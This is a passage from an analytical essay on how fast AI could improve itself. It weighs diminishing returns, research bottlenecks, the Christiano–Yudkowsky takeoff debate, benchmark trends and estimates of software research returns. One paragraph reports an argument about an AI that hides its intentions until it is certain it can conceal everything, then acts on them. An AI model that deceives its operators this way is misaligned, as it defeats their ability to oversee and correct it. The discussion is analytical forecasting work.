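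Even if Chollet is right about the past, his evidence doesn't show whether self-improving AI would speed up or slow down. Linear progress from exponential effort might mean, for example, that each step takes twice as much effort as the last. Progress would then accelerate if each step more than doubled the AI's productivity, and slow down if each step less than doubled it. In human science, a discovery rarely doubles how much research existing scientists can do, so most of the extra effort has had to come from hiring more of them. Chollet may be right that AI would meet the same friction, but the history of science doesn't show how much more research effort AI could put into overcoming it.

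### Limits from complexity and chaos

Some problems would be too hard even for a very intelligent machine. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, gives many examples. If a problem with n parts takes 2^n steps, then a computer a thousand times as powerful can handle only about ten more parts. A critic might infer that a superintelligent AI would face the same limits as we do and get only slightly further.

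In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies that complexity theory describes how fast the required computation grows but leaves out constant factors, so it treats two programs alike even if one is always a million times faster. An AI can also acquire more resources, and a small advantage may have large effects. In chess, for example, a 4-to-1 favourite in each game would win an eleven-game match about 99 percent of the time, ignoring draws. But a small advantage matters most in a contest, where being slightly better than a rival can decide the outcome. The chess example doesn't show that slightly better researchers make discoveries much faster.

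*10 quick takes about AGI* points out that the theory is also mostly about exact methods that work for every version of a problem. A delivery company can save plenty of fuel with a good route even if nobody can compute the best one. A commenter on *Complexity no bar to AI* still considers complexity a reasonable guide, since sorting a list is easy in practice and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, but adds that if complexity ruled out general intelligence, we wouldn't have it either. So the theory gives us good reason to expect that an AI would find some problems intractable, but little reason to think those problems begin just above human ability.

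Chaotic systems impose another kind of limit, because tiny initial differences grow into large ones. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform us in virtually every domain. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom is as large as a bumper.

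This is an unusually pure case of diminishing returns. To predict one more bounce, the player has to measure the ball's starting position five times as precisely, so a thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about four bounces. No amount of intelligence can replace the missing measurement.

The research group AI Impacts argues that the highest possible level of skill is low for tasks that depend on predicting chaotic systems. If people are already near that level in many important tasks, perhaps with the help of narrow AI, a superintelligence would have less of an advantage over them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that some predictions are impossible, such as forecasting the weather more than two weeks ahead, but denies that this would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity.

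How much chaos limits research depends on how often discoveries require impossible predictions. Engineers can often do without such predictions. For example, nobody can forecast every gust of wind on a flight, but an autopilot can correct for each gust as it comes. When prediction fails, researchers can usually run an experiment instead. Chaos therefore seems more likely to make research depend on experiments than to stop it, and experiments take time and equipment that intelligence alone can't supply.

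### How much faster would research go?

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to calculate how much such dependence matters. Jones, who also proposed the burden of knowledge, borrows the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had asked how much being smarter helps with a task and what starts to limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. In Jones's model, the answer depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the whole. He combines the tasks as follows:

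research output = [average of (output on each task)^θ]^(1/θ)

The exponent θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. At θ = 1 the formula gives an ordinary average, so high output on one task can make up for low output on another. Jones thinks research is closer to θ = −1, which gives the harmonic mean. If a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and one of them becomes infinitely productive, the ordinary average becomes infinite but the harmonic mean only rises to 2. At lower values of θ, the weakest task matters even more.

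For a larger example, take θ = −1 and a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and two thirds on people. AI then takes over 90 percent of the tasks that people do, and all the machines become infinitely productive. Jones calculates that research could go at most 225 times as fast. We can reach his figure in four steps:

1. The tasks that people keep originally took a tenth of two thirds of the budget, which is one fifteenth. At θ = −1, the tasks combine as if the laboratory did them one after another, and with the budget spent in the best way, these tasks also took one fifteenth of the time.
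2. Machines now finish everything else instantly, so research goes 15 times as fast.
3. Machines also do everything else for almost nothing. The laboratory can spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks, hire 15 times as many people for them, and get them done 15 times as fast.
4. The two gains multiply, and 15 × 15 = 225.

Thorstad gives a similar example with a much smaller result. If nine tenths of the processes in an algorithm can speed up without limit and the others can't speed up at all, the algorithm becomes only ten times as fast. Most of the difference comes from the third step, since a laboratory can move money to whatever is slowing it down. But that step assumes that wages stay the same and that the new people don't get in each other's way. One laboratory might manage this, but if every laboratory in a field tried to hire 15 times as many experts, there would soon be no more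 to hire.

The figure of 225 also depends on *all* the machines becoming infinitely productive, including microscopes, particle accelerators and other equipment that AI can't replace. The table shows what happens if some of the original spending on machines goes on equipment that doesn't improve. Jones gives only the 225; the other figures follow from his formula.

| Strength of the bottlenecks | All machines become infinitely productive | Half do | None of the original machines do |
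|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (θ = −0.5) | 3,375 times as fast | 79 | 16 |
| Jones's main case (θ = −1) | 225 | 18 | 6 |
| Strongest possible (θ = −∞) | 15 | 4 | 2.5 |

AI performs the same 90 percent of human tasks with infinite skill in every cell, yet the gain ranges from 2.5 to more than 3,000. This form of the objection is much more useful than a general claim that intelligence has diminishing returns, because it shows what we would have to measure.

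The evidence on θ is limited. Jones and a colleague, Mohammad Ahmadpoor, estimated it in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in every field and typically about −1. But they compared teams made up of different people, so the estimates may not apply to teams of people and machines. Jones also argues from his own experience that his computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better as a result.

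He expects the gain to vary greatly between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, a superintelligence might speed up progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, experiments make up more of the work, so the gain may be modest. AI research lies between the two, because its product is software but its experiments need a lot of computing power.

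The share of tasks that AI can do often matters more than how well it does them. If AI took over a quarter of human tasks in the main example, even infinite skill at them would make research only four times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks. Yudkowsky would object that the list of tasks isn't fixed, because clever agents look for ways round whatever is slowing them down. The model can account for this by counting an avoided task as one that AI has taken over, but it can't predict how many tasks can be avoided.

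As long as people keep a fixed share of the tasks, and θ is below zero, even infinitely capable AI speeds up research by a finite factor. Further improvements to the AI then add almost nothing to research effort, and progress slows again as discoveries get harder. But a large one-off gain could still improve a technology greatly before that slowdown. In the earlier example with β = 1, a fixed effort raised a technology from level 100 to 110 in a year. Research going 225 times as fast would raise it to 2,350 in that year. The technology would then need about one more year to double, and two more to double again.

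## Whether capability jumps or climbs a steep curve

AI could go from doing a fraction of human work to far surpassing us within a few years, without any sudden gain. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the reply to Thorstad, expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He thinks significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which would be gradual and continuous but fast and terrifying.

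Hanson also expects very fast growth without a jump. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he guessed that an economy run by machine minds would double every week to month. The smooth equations for self-improvement can produce similarly steep curves.

People who expect a steep climb often agree with Yudkowsky about how fast progress would be once AI could do research better than people, but disagree with him about the period before that. If capability climbs, weaker AIs will have changed the world by then, and people will have had some practice at dealing with them. If it jumps, the world may look fairly normal until shortly before that point.

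### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) makes the best-known case for a steep climb. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would transform the world almost as much. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that this is a reasonable default because most technologies combine many smaller inventions and work passably without some of them. So if engineers can do something well in a year, they can usually do it slightly less well in 0.9 years.

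Investors have a strong financial reason to fund a less capable AI first, which strengthens the argument. Christiano argues that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that would merely transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits.

Christiano turned the question into a testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the 3 or 4 percent that was normal when he wrote. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

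The test is about the speed of growth, so AI could fail it without any jump. In a comment on *A Slow Takeoff Might Still Look Fast*, Christiano treats AI as a perfect substitute for people and adds its output to theirs. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Over the preceding four years, AI output rises from almost nothing to the human level, which doubles the economy if we include some growth in human output. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of AI growth, with human output growing 3 percent a year.

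| AI output multiplies each year by | Growth of the whole economy in the four years before its first one-year doubling | Does a four-year doubling come first? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 213% | Yes |
| 3 | 119% | Yes |
| 4 | 67% | No |
| 10 | 26% | No |

AI output follows a smooth exponential in every row, yet the bottom two rows count as fast takeoffs. Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this test to between 40 and 50 percent, but nearly all of that probability was for scenarios close to the boundary. He also pointed out that people and AI do some work better together than separately, which would slow the takeoff. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose slightly more than threefold, from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026). One company's revenue is a poor guide to total AI output,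 but this growth suggests that a takeoff near the boundary is realistic.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, found that world output may have failed a similar test around the beginning of agriculture, when it seems to have doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The records are sparse, so this is weak evidence that growth changed pace that abruptly without a superintelligence.

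*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using economic growth for this purpose at all. Yudkowsky doubts the test because he thinks governments and companies are slow to adopt new technology. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic. He expects growth to stay near its usual rate until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone. If he is right about adoption, AI capability could climb smoothly for years with little effect on the economy, and Christiano's test would make the climb look like a jump.

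### Many small innovations

Hanson expects AI to progress gradually because he thinks it will improve through many small innovations. A program that makes seventy separate gains of 1 percent over a year doubles in quality without any single week looking unusual, whereas one idea that doubled its quality would cause a jump. His evidence is Engelbart's team, which, as he saw it, had the key ideas about computers but still lacked the thousands of small ones.

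In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson says that research on innovation finds that most of its value comes from many small improvements. He adds that most AI researchers spend their time collecting and implementing small insights. A small community focuses on the overall architecture of a mind, but he says this focus is no evidence that architecture brings huge gains. He also argues that science began when enough people were communicating with one another, without any change in their brains' architecture.

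Textbooks can make progress look simpler than it is because they reduce a field to a few essential ideas. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that living things and industrial economies improve through many small changes, and that we should expect intelligence to do the same. He would like to see examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that made a large difference to performance.

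Even many small innovations could put one project far ahead if it kept them to itself. According to Hanson, the best competitor tends to get further ahead of the rest when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning one round helps win the next. The lead tends to be smaller when competitors can learn each other's methods or use the same standards. He thinks farming and industry led to less inequality between competitors than some earlier innovations did, mainly because information leaked more easily.

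Yudkowsky accepted these conditions but added another, how quickly a competitor can use what it produces in its own further work. An AI company may be able to use its AI to design the next one, whereas a car company can't use its cars to design much better cars. A small lead in AI could therefore grow before rivals had time to copy anything. This would still require a strong feedback loop, and Hanson doubted that AIs would gain more from earlier successes than human teams that build their own tools do.

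Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how much of building AI depends on large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. Yudkowsky describes exhausting himself on a walk while trying to work out why he believed his own answer, which suggests how little evidence there was in 2008. He guessed, though, that their dispute arose because Hanson treated artificial minds as cheaper and more numerous humans, and ignored what would happen if someone enlarged, sped up or redesigned them. Hanson replied that he had discussed faster minds, and that any model for forecasting the world has to leave out detail.

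### Precursors that make little difference

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff speeds*, then debated it directly with Christiano. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that a slightly worse AI will come first, but he argues that it could have much less effect than its successor, because usefulness can have thresholds (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

His examples come from several fields:

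- An hour before Fermi's reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could. People had built earlier nuclear devices, but without much net power output.
- The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but these weren't machines that flew 80 percent more slowly.
- DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape.
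- No earlier company had 95 percent of the ideas behind Amazon and now has a tenth of its market value.

The Amazon example is weaker than the others. Customers usually pick the best shop available, so a slightly worse rival may get very little business even if it would have done well alone. A precursor of a transformative AI wouldn't face that competition at first, because it would be the best AI in the world until its successor appeared.

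Yudkowsky's example of an AI that hides its intentions is harder to answer, because it concerns a threshold in the AI's circumstances. An AI that could conceal 95 percent of what its actions meant would have good reason to behave well, since its operators would catch it if it didn't. Once it was certain it could conceal everything, it might act on its intentions at once. A small gain in ability would then completely change its behaviour, and the previous version would have given little sign of this.

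Christiano similarly argues that an AI mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that a reactor behaves very differently when each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones than when it leads to 1.001. But the difference takes many generations to appear. After a hundred generations, the reaction is about 10 percent smaller at 0.999 and about 10 percent larger at 1.001. After ten thousand, it has almost died out at 0.999 and is some 22,000 times as large at 1.001. Ten thousand generations can pass within minutes in a reactor, but if each round of AI improvement took a week, that many rounds would take almost two centuries. Crossing such a threshold therefore allows growth to continue, but people would experience it as a jump only if each round were fast enough.

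Christiano replies that if some AI could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, an AI years earlier could have done it in a month, and the earlier AI would already have taken off. He expects AI to overtake human researchers at about the point where it makes improvements as fast as they do. At some stage AI would double the speed of the whole field, and that speed might double again six months later and again three months after that.

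He makes an exception for the case where people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day started doing so. He thinks a sudden takeoff would then be very likely, because the unused ability would have built up and would take effect all at once, much as with a hardware overhang.

### Crowded fields and overlooked paths

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that jumps are more common in fields where few people are working, but Yudkowsky sees AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, as a break in the trend. Christiano attributes the rapid progress to a large laboratory taking over a problem on which individual programmers had set the earlier records. He doubts that anyone could repeat this in a field that had already received trillions of dollars of research funding. He says he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI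 research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

Yudkowsky answers that the money might go to the wrong place. Governments were spending enormous sums on military research when a small part of it led to the atomic bomb. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with what the world spent on transportation. Likewise, the AI industry could spend trillions while one company puts $1 billion into the design that matters before anyone else has put $100 million into it. He thinks Christiano assumes there will be no promising directions left that most investors have missed.

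Yudkowsky and Christiano thus disagree about whether a decisive threshold exists, and whether the first design to cross it will come from an area many well-funded teams are already exploring. Yudkowsky suggests the decisive system might be the first whose abilities keep growing with more computing power, the first with fully general intelligence, or the first whose self-improvement sustains itself. Christiano calls this the real disagreement and says he doesn't believe any of the three.

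AI has become much more crowded since 2021, when Christiano put total spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Not all of that is for AI, and money spent on data centres isn't research spending. Still, researchers are now less likely to miss a simple improvement to today's most popular designs. The spending is much weaker evidence against a jump from an unpopular design, which is the kind Byrnes expects.

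### What they could bet on

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for past surprises without saying in advance what he expected. They spent much of their exchange looking for something to bet on, but found few events before a takeoff on which their predictions differed.

Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, at first looked like a promising subject for a bet. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would greatly surprise him, which made his prediction hard to bet against. Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow 10 percent in some year before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that growth clearly due to AI would support Christiano's view, but Yudkowsky could win a bet on it only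 if the catastrophe came first.

Christiano made a clearer prediction about Nvidia, the company that designs most of the chips used for AI. He expected competitors to erode its high prices, as his view of crowded fields implies, though he said he knew few of the details. Five years later, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $96 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Revenue doesn't measure how far prices exceed costs, but Nvidia's growth shows that one company can stay important for years in a field that attracts vast investment. That matters much more for who would control a powerful AI than for whether its abilities would jump.

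Christiano and Yudkowsky later found a better prediction for comparing their views. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave AI less than an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky thought this outcome about twice as likely as Christiano did, it should roughly double the odds we give to his view relative to Christiano's. On this evidence alone, someone who started out thinking Christiano twice as likely to be right should now consider them about equally likely to be right. But the result doesn't distinguish a jump from steady improvement at a faster rate than Christiano expected.

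### Jumps in past technologies

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), AI Impacts looked for jumps in 37 trends in the history of technology, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the length of the longest bridge. The researchers measured a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled. If a record had been rising by a metre a year and an inventor suddenly raised it by 30 metres, the jump was worth about 30 years.

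They found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, along with 53 smaller or less certain cases. The most extreme was the development of nuclear weapons, which increased explosive energy per kilogram by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, cut the time needed to send a short message from days to hours. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, similarly cut the time people needed to cross. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the record temperature for superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance.

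These cases fit the causes that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* proposes. Some jumps happen because a technology can't work until all its parts are in place. A fission bomb missing one essential part is mostly useless, however much money its builders have spent. Other jumps happen because hardly anyone had been trying to make progress. AI Impacts' list also includes an enormous ship and a very long bridge, which suggests that some jumps happen because somebody decided to pay for a much bigger version of something that already existed.

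A jump in one measure may barely change another. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar with the arrival of nuclear weapons. The first telegraph cable carried messages much faster than a ship, but it failed within weeks. This supports Christiano's view that progress tends to be smoother in the things people are trying hardest to improve, although explosive power per dollar hardly captures the importance of being able to destroy a city with one bomb.

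We can't use the figure of ten large jumps in 37 trends as the probability of a jump in AI. The researchers chose many of the trends because somebody had suggested that they contained a jump. Many of the trends also cover centuries, so the chance of a large jump in any particular year is much lower. But people measure AI in hundreds of ways, and it would be surprising if none of those measures ever jumped. To estimate how likely a sudden takeoff is, we would need to know how often jumps happen in something as broad and as heavily funded as the ability to do research.

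Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them rarer in fast-moving fields. A technology that improves 2 percent a year makes a ten-year jump if it suddenly gets 22 percent better, while one that doubles every year would have to get about a thousand times better. An AI company could release a system three years ahead of the trend, which might be frightening but would fall well short of a ten-year jump.

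### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

The first large dispute about jumps in modern AI concerned language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose sharply in versions trained with more than about 2 × 10^22 floating-point operations. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this rise.

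Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argue that many of the sudden gains come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is that probability raised to the fifth power.

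| Chance of getting each digit right | Share of five-digit answers that are entirely right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with model size, whereas counting only perfect answers showed almost no improvement and then a rapid rise. They also examined a large collection of language tests and found that more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring methods. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option highest. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, and that a finer measure sometimes improved while the test score stayed flat.

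This is good evidence that the underlying skill often improves gradually, so better measurements might give us some warning. But the all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters. A payment with one wrong digit is wrong, and a long program may be useless until every part works. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore support Christiano about how models improve, but the same arithmetic also supports Yudkowsky, as an example of a threshold in usefulness. Even in this example, usefulness passes through 17 and 59 percent as it rises. It would only jump if developers went from 50 to 99 percent accuracy in one step.

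### A steady index and a steep test

More recent results show the same contrast on a larger scale. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score for each model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 with o1 in December 2024 and 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra averages about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch had estimated for the period since 2024.

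Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. A sudden increase in that rate would count as a discontinuity by Christiano's definition, even though the score itself didn't jump. With only a few years of data, it is hard to tell whether the rate rose all at once or over several months. Either way, new methods can evidently speed up progress without producing one model that is far better than all earlier ones.

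Results on ARC-AGI-3 look very different. The test is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which an AI has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all of them. The best score among leading AI models at its release in March 2026 was 0.50 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on comparable terms on September 3, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

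A steady rise in general ability can produce a steep rise on a single test, because each test covers only a limited range of ability, and models go from failing almost everything to passing almost everything as they move through it. At 16 points a year, the ECI rises by 8 points in six months. If each point doubles a model's odds of success on some test, those 8 points multiply the odds by 256, which raises a score of 0.5 percent (odds of 1 to 199) to about 56 percent.

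The intermediate result from July fits this explanation fairly well. If we treat the scores as chances of success, the odds rose about threefold a month from March to July, and at nearly the same rate from July to September. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and each came from a different model. But they show that AI passed through the middle of the range, which fits a steep climb better than a single jump from failure to success.

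The ECI could also hide a real jump. Because it combines many tests, it rises only modestly if one skill suddenly improves. That would be a serious problem if the skill were the one AI still needed to carry out research without people. A steady index is therefore good evidence against a general jump so far, but weaker evidence against a jump in any particular ability.

Part of a rise can also come from outside the model. An AI takes a test like ARC-AGI-3 through a *harness*, a program that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and may help it keep track of what has happened. The 62.7 percent comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats models from all companies alike. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the information given to the model. If we compared that score with the 0.50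 percent from March, we would credit six months of better models with a gain that came partly from the change of harness. The Next Web (2026) made this point in the title of its article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The harness cut the failure rate from 37 percent to 0.1 percent without any change to the model. A fairly cheap addition can evidently bring out ability that a model already has, as Yudkowsky warns. But Astra had already passed most of the test without the harness. A stronger example for Yudkowsky would be a harness that took a model from near zero to near 100 percent on a task that many companies had been trying hard to automate.

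### Slower research and the size of a jump

Diminishing returns would make the curve less steep, but how much time they add to crossing a threshold depends on how wide the threshold is. Suppose AI becomes able to do research alone as its ability rises from 95 to 105 on some scale. If AI gains ten points a year, it crosses this range in a year, which is close to a jump. If research gets harder and AI gains only one point a year, the change is gradual, taking a decade, and companies have plenty of time to sell and study half-capable versions.

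Now suppose the ability depends on one missing component and is useless without it. Slower research might delay finding that component by twenty years, but AI would still go from useless to capable when someone found it. If chips kept improving in the meantime, the hardware overhang would make the jump larger.

The figures on research productivity don't show whether AI capability jumps or climbs a steep curve. Bloom and colleagues would have found the same average whether progress came from a thousand equal steps or from three big ideas and a lot of fruitless work.

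Slower research could still make a jump more or less likely, depending on how companies respond. If they hire more researchers, as chipmakers did when returns diminished, they will probably search more of the nearby possibilities and leave fewer large gains for one team to find. If they instead put all their money into the few methods that still reliably work, they may leave unpopular designs to small groups, which is where Yudkowsky expects surprises to come from.

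## How fast AI research is getting harder

The returns to research, r, were about 5 for computer chips and about 0.3 for the whole American economy. If an AI did its own research, its progress would keep speeding up with an r of 5 but soon slow down with an r of 0.3. An r above 1 for AI software could lead to a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better software accelerates progress without any more chips. Software includes training techniques and neural network design, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* distinguishes from faster chips and larger clusters. Most central estimates of r for AI software are a little above 1, but they are so uncertain that the true value could easily be below 1.

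### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate r, as with Moore's law, is to divide the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose an AI company has 10 researchers one year, 30 the next and 90 the year after. Meanwhile, the computing power its software needs for a given job falls to a third every year. Research effort and software efficiency both triple every year, so r is 1.

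Now suppose AI takes over all the research and the company stops buying chips. Once the software is three times as efficient, the same chips can run three times as many AI researchers. The company has needed that much more research effort for each tripling of efficiency, so the software keeps tripling every year. If efficiency had quadrupled every year with the same hiring, r would have been about 1.26 (the logarithm of 4 divided by the logarithm of 3), and progress would speed up once AI took over. If efficiency had only doubled, r would have been 0.63, and progress would slow down.

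Research productivity falls by two thirds a year in all three cases, so we couldn't tell from that fall alone whether the company was heading for an explosion.

### Estimates for several kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four kinds of software by comparing published rates of improvement with growth in the number of people who had written papers on each subject. The growth in authors shown here follows from their figures.

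| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Yearly growth in authors | r | 90% range for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
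| Linear programming, which finds the best plan within simple limits, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision, but their r is far higher because few new people worked on them. Rapid progress in AI therefore does not by itself show that r is high. The ranges are wide because each estimate rests on one average rate of improvement. For the same reason, it is impossible to test whether the standard equation fits these fields.

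The data are much better for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers publish its strength and the number of tests they run on it. Erdil and colleagues converted each gain in strength into the extra computing speed that would have brought the same gain. Measured this way, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year between 2013 and 2024, while the number of tests grew by 23 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. But this method is reliable only when both have settled into steady growth, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

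A statistical model that allows for jumps gives an estimate of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Changing the method was therefore enough to move the estimate from well above 1 to below it. Erdil and colleagues trust the lower estimate more, but the true value could still be above 1.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson draw a more confident conclusion about AI software as a whole. They argue that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put r above 1. They infer that the first AI able to do all of AI research might create far better AI within months, even without more chips.

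Cunningham and colleagues cite the same two studies as evidence that progress in AI software would not accelerate without additional feedback. This is consistent with an r above 1, because such an r leads to acceleration only if research effort grows along with the software.

### How Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the estimate for computer vision and adjusts it for the ways an explosion would differ from past research.

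| Reason for the adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training, for example by fine-tuning them | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get larger computers, which bring new easy discoveries | 1.7 |
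| Returns will probably have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment matters because software can improve in ways that are hard to compare. Ord points out that a model based only on efficiency describes an explosion of labour, in which AI workers become more numerous but not smarter. Davidson and Houlden try to include the gain in ability by asking how many extra copies of the old AI would be as useful as a smarter one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that each doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, and they use a value of 2.

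Without this adjustment, Davidson and Houlden's final estimate of r would be 0.6 instead of 1.2. Keeping it but leaving out the adjustment for larger computers would give 2.1. Changing one judgement can therefore move the estimate across the threshold of 1. To allow for this, they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in which equal percentage steps are equally likely. This gives about a 58 percent chance that r is above 1.

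Eth and Davidson also draw heavily on the estimates by Erdil and colleagues. We shouldn't count the three studies as independent confirmations that r is above 1, since an error in the original data would affect them all.

### What different values of r would mean

Davidson and Houlden use their estimates to simulate an intelligence explosion. They imagine an AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much thinking, but they expect its software progress to become only about 8 times as fast (range 2 to 32), because the copies would partly duplicate each other's work and would have no extra computing power for experiments.

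What happens next depends on r. In their model, the time software takes to double changes after each doubling according to this rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. Davidson and Houlden assume p = 0.3, so twice as many researchers make progress about 1.2 times as fast. In their definition, software doubles when it becomes as useful as twice as many copies of the old AI. They estimate that it has recently doubled every three months. After an eightfold speed-up, it would double about every 11 days.

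We can use their rule to calculate how long AI would take to make several years' worth of progress at the recent rate. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, so if computing power stays fixed, software has to provide all the progress. Three years of progress then takes 24 doublings of software, and ten years takes 80. The table assumes that r stays constant.

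| r | Time for three years of progress | Time for ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17 months | 37 years |
| 1 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 10 months |

Whether r is just above or just below 1 modestly affects how quickly the first three years' worth of progress happens, but it makes an enormous difference over the first ten. Even with r at 0.8, the initial speed-up would produce three years' worth of progress in less than a year and a half. Showing that r is slightly below 1 would therefore rule out a long explosion, but not a short burst that could still be hard to manage.

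Davidson and Houlden ran their simulation across the full ranges of their estimates and found about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such rapid progress would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

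### How fast AI software improves

Researchers disagree about r partly because they disagree about how quickly AI software has been improving. The table shows several estimates of that speed and the value of r each would imply if research effort doubled every year. The GPT-2 figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues, and the others appear in Davidson and Houlden.

| What the estimate measures | Doubling time | Yearly improvement | r if effort doubles every year |
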